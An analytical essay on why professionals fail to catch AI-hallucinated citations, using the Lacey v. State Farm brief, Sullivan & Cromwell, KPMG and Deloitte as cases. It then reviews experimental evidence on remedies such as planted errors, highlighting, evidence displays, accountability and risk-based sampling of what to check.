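Jackie Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, and wanted to see internal documents that the company claimed were legally privileged. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as a special master to handle the dispute, and in April 2025 he asked both sides for a short brief. Wilner's order and the lawyers' sworn declarations, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), show how invented cases got into Lacey's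 brief.

A partner at Ellis George was preparing for a trial due to start on 14 April, the day the brief was due. He prepared an outline with case citations using Google's Gemini and AI legal research tools from CoCounsel and Westlaw. On 9 April, he emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and nobody there asked whether he had used it.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
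| Partner, Ellis George | Wrote the outline, approved the final revisions and took charge of filing | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |
| Associate, K&L Gates | Wrote the draft and checked the cases he had found himself | Someone had already checked the citations in the outline |
| Partner, K&L Gates | Gave high-level comments on the draft | Ellis George would check the citations before filing |

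An associate at Ellis George also worked on the draft, but she is not among the lawyers who gave declarations.

Wilner later found that about nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and that at least two of the cases did not exist. He noticed the first errors because the brief interested him, not because it looked suspicious. It quoted one decision as holding that "An insurer cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith", the holding Lacey needed. When he looked up the decisions on Westlaw, he could not find that case, or a long quotation that the brief attributed to another. He wrote that he had almost included the bogus material in one of his own orders.

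Wilner emailed the lawyers about the two citations around four that afternoon. Two hours later, he received a version that corrected those two but still contained about six AI errors. The K&L Gates associate had checked the replacement text. The K&L Gates partner was confident that the problem went no further and attributed it to formatting and uploading trouble. Neither knew that AI had supplied some of the research.

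Wilner then ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. Within three days, all three had gone through every citation and listed the errors. They could evidently do this check quickly but had skipped it before filing. The Ellis George partner conceded that no one had confirmed the accuracy of some citations from his outline.

Even the three lists were not independent. Their wording is nearly identical, and the Ellis George partner said he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. All three cite a real 2001 Ohio decision for the point the invented case had made, and place it in volume 9 of the state's reports instead of volume 91.

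The associate checked the cases he had found himself but not those from the outline, although his skill and deadline were the same for both. The obvious difference is that the outline cases came from a senior lawyer at the associate's former firm, whose standards he trusted. The comparison isn't perfect, because he had to read his own cases to choose them, so checking them took little extra work.

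Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle", threw out Lacey's briefs on the issue and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. K&L Gates had blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without training, but that did not stop them from receiving AI-generated research from another firm.

### A citation review that missed the errors

In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge to admit that an emergency motion it had filed nine days earlier contained AI hallucinations. The firm was acting for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Opposing counsel, Boies Schiller Flexner, had alerted it to the errors. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that Boies Schiller represents some of the debtors objecting in the case.

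Sullivan & Cromwell had two safeguards that should have caught the errors first. The firm requires its lawyers to check everything an AI tool gives them, and in compulsory training it teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything". It told the judge that its lawyers had not followed its AI policies. It wrote that its general procedure for reviewing citations also "did not identify" the errors.

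That wording could mean that a reviewer looked up the citations and missed the errors, that a reviewer approved them without looking, or that nobody carried out the review. Carrier Management (2026) calls the procedure a "secondary review process", which makes it sound as though a second person read the motion. The firm didn't say whether anyone had, and it didn't name the drafter or the tool.

The firm's list of corrections covers 21 paragraphs and notes in the motion, and doesn't separate AI errors from manual ones. It also covers 21 passages in five other filings from the same case, where the firm believes AI played no part in the errors. Many of these are minor, such as a wrong paragraph number, but they include wrong titles for two reports on forced labour in scam operations. If the firm used the same review procedure for all the filings, that procedure was missing ordinary mistakes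 too. This suggests the AI errors got through because the review was weak or hurried, rather than because the AI text was unusually convincing.

### KPMG and Deloitte

The consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), in October 2025. It included case studies of organisations in many countries. Investigators at GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found the report through an automated search, according to the company's *Chasing the Hallucinations*. They judged that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 distorted a real source, usually by changing its title, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

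The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the Financial Times verified the errors in the KPMG report, and that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed its claims about their use of AI. KPMG then withdrew the report from some websites, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*.

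GPTZero also checked whether the 33 sources it could trace supported the claims they were cited for. It labeled 12 as supporting the claim, 7 as supporting part of it and 14 as not supporting it. Only one of the five accurately cited sources fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 with distorted citations. A reviewer who only confirmed that each source existed would have passed a real article about UBS that, according to GPTZero, does not describe agentic AI.

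It is much less clear who was supposed to check the report. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI* quotes a spokesperson saying that KPMG expects its people to validate content and verify sources. This is the firm's policy and does not show whether anyone followed it. GPTZero infers from the consistent pattern of errors that an AI tool generated the citations, and suspects that nobody at KPMG double-checked them. Both are reasonable guesses, but GPTZero sells a citation checker and did not see KPMG's review process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) treats the tool and the extent of AI use as unconfirmed.

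KPMG issued versions for individual countries, including Belgium, with a different foreword and contact details but generally the same text, so staff in more than one country could have noticed the errors. Someone may have checked some of the citations. Nine consecutive citations are in a different format from the rest, and they include four of the five accurate ones. GPTZero suggests that a more accurate tool produced them or a person edited them.

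More than seven months passed between the report's publication and GPTZero's investigation. During that time, several trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered the report, and some repeated its claims.

Deloitte Australia had a similar failure in 2025, in a report for the Australian government's employment department on the system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, knew the field well enough to notice that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her specialty. The book did not exist. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000. As with KPMG, we know much more about how the errors became public than about who at the firm was supposed to find them.

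### How many court cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions involving hallucinated material. He includes cases where the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, along with some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The list had 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026). The list grew by about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions.

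Vaquill counted 885 American cases (59%) involving people who represented themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. It gives no such split for the rest of the world. In October 2025, an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) drew on 114 American cases involving lawyers. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but the number of cases involving lawyers has clearly grown several times over in a year.

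More lawyers may be using AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases, so that growth does not show that lawyers have become more careless. Nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the list. Only 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

### Testing the three explanations

An invented case is one of the easiest errors to find, since a lawyer can catch it by searching for the citation in a legal database. If each search takes two minutes, checking all 27 citations in Lacey's brief takes less than an hour. Checking five at random would have given an 89% chance of finding at least one of the nine faulty ones. When errors this easy to find survive review, the reviewer probably skipped the check rather than missed them while checking.

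KPMG's citations were harder for outsiders to check because they had no web addresses, so GPTZero had to work out which sources they referred to. But an author who had read a source could have confirmed its title in seconds.

The theory that people stop checking because errors are rare fits these documents badly. A third of the citations in Lacey's brief were faulty, as were 40 of KPMG's 45 citations. If looking up a citation costs $10 and one in three is faulty, checking is worthwhile whenever a faulty citation would cost more than $30. Anyone who knew the error rate and expected nobody else to check would have checked.

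The explanation holds only if reviewers were relying on earlier experience. The K&L Gates partner relied on his experience of working with a trusted colleague, not of using AI. The Ellis George partner had only recently come across CoCounsel, at a training session, so he had not had years of good results from it. Careful users of such tools would also see few long runs without an error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that put the hallucination rates of leading legal research tools at 17% to 33%. Even at 17%, the chance of ten answers in a row without a hallucination is about 16%.

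Polished writing partly explains why these errors passed review. The invented quotations in Lacey's brief made their points more neatly than the real decisions did, and they impressed an experienced judge. But polish does not explain why the associate checked one group of citations and not the other. The lawyers also filed an intermediate version of the brief with random letters in the middle of an invented quotation. The Ellis George partner blamed a typing error and a glitch during uploading, so perhaps no reviewer saw the letters. KPMG's endnotes had visible flaws too. Many named the same company twice, as author and publisher or as author and in the title.

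Layered review fits Lacey best, because each of the three lawyers assumed that someone else had checked the citations or would. This differs slightly from the loafing in the experiments on shared effort, where people knew their job and did less of it, because the lawyers had never settled whose job it was to check. Their account is convenient, since relying on a respected colleague sounds better than not bothering, but they gave it under oath and Wilner accepted it.

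The other cases offer less support for the layered-review explanation. Sullivan & Cromwell had two layers of review, but we don't know whether the drafter relied on the second. Most people who represent themselves have no colleague to rely on, so the explanation probably doesn't apply to most of the American cases on Charlotin's list. Riana Pfefferkorn, who wrote the Stanford analysis, notes that many such people cannot afford a lawyer and depend on free or cheap AI tools (quoted in Willison, 2025). They may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or how to look one up. The list doesn't record the size of the lawyers' firms, so we can't tell from it how many lawyers had a colleague who might have checked their work.

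### Why these failures came to light

Case reports leave out the checks that worked. Suppose AI tools put invented citations into 1,000 briefs, reviewers catch 950 before filing, and opponents expose 40 of the remaining 50. The public sees only those 40 failures. It would see the same 40 if there had been only 50 faulty briefs and reviewers had caught none.

The cases also over-represent documents with many errors, so they are weaker evidence against the rare-errors explanation. A judge who looks up five of a brief's 27 citations has an 89% chance of finding a problem if nine are faulty, but only a 19% chance if one is. Even if briefs with one faulty citation were ten times as common as briefs with nine, those with nine would make up about a third of the briefs the judge caught. Reviewers may routinely miss rare errors that never lead to a publicized case.

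Invented references are also much easier for outsiders to find than faulty reasoning. Recognising a bad argument usually takes expertise, and people are more likely to disagree about whether an argument is bad than about whether a cited case exists. If 100 documents with each kind of error passed review, and outsiders exposed 80 with invented references and five with faulty reasoning, invented references would look 16 times as common when they were equally common.

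Finally, someone needs a reason to look for errors. Opposing lawyers gain from discrediting a filing and are sometimes paid for it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their fake citations. GPTZero had a reason to look because it had software to sell. The count of court cases depends heavily on Charlotin, who told Bloomberg that keeping up the list was "starting to feel a bit too much".

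The bank's memo has no such reader. Outsiders cannot check the ratio of 4.1 against the accounts without both documents, and the borrower has little reason to complain about a figure that makes it look safer than it is. If the loan later goes bad, the bank may well blame the economy and never reopen the memo.

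## Trials of remedies, and what they show about causes

A trial of a remedy can also test an explanation. If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, they should find a larger share of them when errors become common again. But most remedies change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. A reviewer who objects to everything will also find more errors, so a good trial counts needless queries and time spent as well as errors found.

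### Planted errors and bursts of frequent targets

Many airports make threats less rare for their baggage screeners by using software to project stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs onto scans of real bags. Screeners get feedback on whether they found each planted threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of them. The study had no comparison group of screeners who saw no planted threats, so we don't know whether planting them raised the detection rate.

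The 88% may also overstate how well screeners would find real threats. In a separate rating of 600 of the planted images, 51 screeners judged that about a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene. If screeners at the airport had found all of those, they would have found only about 82% of the rest. A bank that planted errors in its memos would have the same problem if it used implausible errors, such as a ratio of 41, instead of realistic ones, such as a figure from last year's column.

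The best laboratory evidence comes from the luggage experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. As Chen and Howe describe the design in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), people searched 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback during the bursts. People then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, adding these bursts was the only one of seven remedies in the 2007 paper that increased detection of rare targets. Making people respond more slowly did not help.

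The bursts also increased false alarms. People were about as good as before at telling targets from harmless objects, but they needed less evidence to report a target. Between the bursts, they found more targets even though targets were just as rare. This supports the rare-errors explanation of why checks fail, but it doesn't show why people skip checks, because everyone had to look at every image.

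Bursts also add a lot of work, since these added 400 images to every 1,000. Suppose similar bursts raised the analyst's detection rate for doubtful figures from 38% to 81%, the two rates in the earlier model. At an error rate of 2%, the bank would save about $12 per memo after paying for the extra needless queries. But reviewing 40 extra memos for every 100 real ones, at $30 each, would cost $12 per real memo, roughly canceling the saving.

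It is unclear how long the gain lasts. In a test described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport staff searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. They detected threats better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, though practice may explain some of it. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which the effect of a burst wore off over a few dozen images.

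*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) found a more lasting effect. In this online study, 803 people judged whether skin lesions were cancerous, in blocks of 80 images. When half the lesions in a block were cancerous and people received feedback, they reported cancer more readily throughout the next block. Wolfe found no sign that this effect faded as the delay between blocks increased from minutes to days. False alarms generally rose too. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. But even in the low-prevalence blocks, 20% of lesions were cancerous, so the study does not show how long the effect would last if only 2% were.

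Feedback can also make the problem worse. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, and this shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. If the bank told the analyst after every sound memo that she had been right to approve it, she might learn to expect no errors. Feedback on planted errors would avoid this. The finding about feedback comes from comparing different studies, though. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, so the average may overstate the effect of rarity.

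Chen and Howe also compared planted targets with a second reviewer. In one condition, two people searched each image for a target that appeared in 4% of them, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Participants knew about the planted targets and why they were there, but in the first experiment they still searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in the two-person condition.

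In a second experiment with more realistic images, both detections and false alarms rose, and people distinguished targets from harmless shapes about equally well in both conditions. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. The experiments had only seven pairs of searchers each, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

All these experiments used images. Seeding errors in AI output has been recommended more than it has been tested. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests periodically inserting errors into AI output, tracking whether reviewers find them, and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command planted an error in an AI agent's work, but it measured how many people noticed, not whether planting errors made them more careful.

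If the bank ran such a trial and the analyst began opening the accounts, she might be doing so because she wanted a good score, rather than because errors had become more common. To find out which, the bank could plant errors for two groups of analysts and tell only one group that managers would see individual results. Before the memos were used in a lending decision, the bank would also have to remove any planted errors that the analysts had missed.

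A simpler remedy is to change the question. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with 125 adults in total, in which people identified the item most similar to the target instead of saying whether a target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect without training. The bank could ask the analyst which figure in each memo is most likely to be wrong. She could no longer answer "none", but she would still need to check the accounts to find out whether the figure she chose was wrong.

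### Highlighting, and deciding first

If polished writing lacks the cues that used to prompt people to check, marking doubtful passages should help by restoring them. Accenture and MIT tested this with 140 of Accenture's research staff, who had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using ChatGPT's output. One group saw correct passages, possible errors and omissions highlighted, another saw only the possible errors and omissions highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

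*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that the fullest highlighting helped users detect more errors and omissions but made the task take longer. The intermediate version seemed to balance detection and speed best. Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and his article gives no detection rates or times, so readers cannot judge whether the extra errors found were worth the extra time.

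The highlighting tool was also hypothetical. A real tool would have to identify doubtful passages itself, and it might fail to mark the errors that the drafting tool had made. In the earlier circuit-board experiment, people who worked after the robot inspector missed more of the defects it had left unmarked. Highlighting could similarly lead the analyst to check the marked figures and trust the rest.

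Later work is less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers with advice from a language model. One version highlighted words the model was uncertain about. Another only implied the answer, so people had to work it out. A third carried a permanent disclaimer. Each version reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. Some became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignoring it when they should have listened.

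Highlighting tells people where to look, so it could help them find more errors even if polish had not caused the misses. Atlassian's "Early Draft" label is a better test in this respect because it did not point to any particular passage. A trial could also add the same highlighting to rough and polished drafts. If polish hides errors by removing cues, highlighting should help more with the polished drafts.

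A more forceful remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think first, using decisions about nutrition. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the AI's suggestions, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Bo and colleagues' implied answers, a milder way of making people do some of the thinking, shifted reliance without making it more accurate.

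At the bank, the analyst could calculate the ratio from the accounts before the software showed her the memo. She would get 1.4 and see that 4.1 was wrong. But this makes the check compulsory, so it would catch the error whether she had been skipping checks because errors were rare, the memo looked finished or she was busy. It also uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

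*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI's work help people check facts. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The main experiments used the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, on which it was right only 60.5% of the time. One group checked these sentences without help, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's work.

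People who saw only the AI's search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right (86%), but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Showing the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but showing the verdict alone did not clearly lower it.

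This experiment varied whether people saw the AI's decision or just the information behind it, so it is stronger evidence than the earlier finding that people supported by a language model were worse at detecting errors.

The benefit of showing evidence is less certain than the harm from showing verdicts. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, which is not very convincing because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with none. The improvement also disappeared in a later round, after people from the same pool had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. In that round, showing the full output with verdicts and confidence significantly lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences.

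Blanchard and colleagues cite another 2025 experiment, by Kim and colleagues, that found a similar pattern. Explanations alone made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, while explanations can make an answer feel complete. If links from each figure to the accounts cut the analyst's cost per check from $30 to $6, checking would be worthwhile at error rates above 0.375% instead of 1.875%.

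### Warnings

A general warning is easy to add but seems to achieve little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which some medical students saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The notice made no significant difference to how they responded to the tool's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. These studies measured whether people relied on the AI, so they could have missed extra checks that failed to find an error.

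Jain and colleagues warned participants in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead them, but they still relied too much on its verdicts. Everyone who had the AI's help saw warnings, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done worse without the warnings.

A general warning doesn't help the analyst choose which memo to check, and she probably already knows that the tool makes mistakes. Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. If the bank had checked enough memos to know that the tool often confuses profit before restructuring charges with profit after them, it could warn the analyst about that.

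### Making layers of review work

If people check less because others share the job, making one person answerable should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer of the errors that automation encourages when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that the bank should hold the analyst accountable for the accuracy of her memos, not just for finishing her quota.

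Accountability gives even a lone reviewer more reason to check, so the result doesn't establish that people had been relying on colleagues. A better test of the layered-review explanation would make one person in a group of three answerable, do the same for people working alone, and see whether accountability helps more in the group. The earlier monitoring experiment came close to this, since partners who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone. Sharing results anonymously, as Coney proposes, could lose that benefit unless each reviewer also learned her own score and knew that her manager would see it.

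Hiding earlier verdicts directly addresses the problem of trusting a colleague too much. The experiments with hidden and visible inspection marks support this remedy, as do Jain and colleagues' results, though theirs concern an AI's verdicts rather than a colleague's signature. The bank could give the manager the relevant pages of the accounts without showing him whether the analyst had approved the memo. This would not help if the manager and analyst received the same out-of-date accounts. The compliance officer would still need to know that someone had made the first check.

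Giving each reviewer a different question is a way to catch errors that they would all otherwise miss. Chen and Howe report that in a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, two people who searched the same images tended to miss the same targets. Suppose half the errors in the bank's memos are wrong figures and half are omissions, and a reviewer finds 80% of whichever kind she looks for. Two independent reviewers who both check figures will find 96% of the wrong figures but none of the omissions, or 48% of all errors. If one checks figures and the other looks for omissions, they will find 80% of all errors.

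Asking people a different question doesn't automatically help. Jain and colleagues gave one group an AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. That group did no better than people without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Seeing both arguments may not have made it any easier to tell which was right.

### Checking everything, a sample, or what matters most

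Remedies that make people check more are useful only if the extra checks are worth making. Suppose 1% of the bank's 1,000 memos contain an error, and a check costs $30 and catches 80% of errors. An uncaught error costs $11,000 on average for the 100 largest loans and $1,000 for the others.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors left | Loss from those errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | 10 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
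| Check everything | $30,000 | 2 | $4,000 | $34,000 |
| Check 100 memos at random | $3,000 | 9.2 | $18,400 | $21,400 |
| Check the 100 largest loans | $3,000 | 9.2 | $11,200 | $14,200 |

Checking the largest loans misses as many wrong memos as checking a random sample, but the bank loses much less money on the ones it misses. Loan size is also a safer guide to what to check than a memo's appearance, because good writing cannot hide the size of a loan.

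Jain and colleagues instead used the AI's confidence to choose which sentences people judged. When people judged only the 280 least certain sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people could also see the AI's evidence. If a majority vote of people had decided every sentence, accuracy would have been 80.6%, which is worse than not involving people at all. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the combined results slightly.

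Reducing the number of wrong verdicts by about 70 took roughly 100 hours of work, because several people judged each sentence, at about 15 judgements an hour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. The bank would also need a tool that reports its confidence reliably, and its current tool does not.

The same question applies to every remedy in this section. If planted errors or a stern manager led the analyst to check the 900 smaller loans as well, she would find about seven more errors, and the remedy would look successful in a trial that counted only the errors found. But the checks would cost $27,000 and prevent $7,200 in losses. Checking all of these loans would be worthwhile if their error rate rose above 3.75%, so the bank should still check a few at random to monitor the rate.
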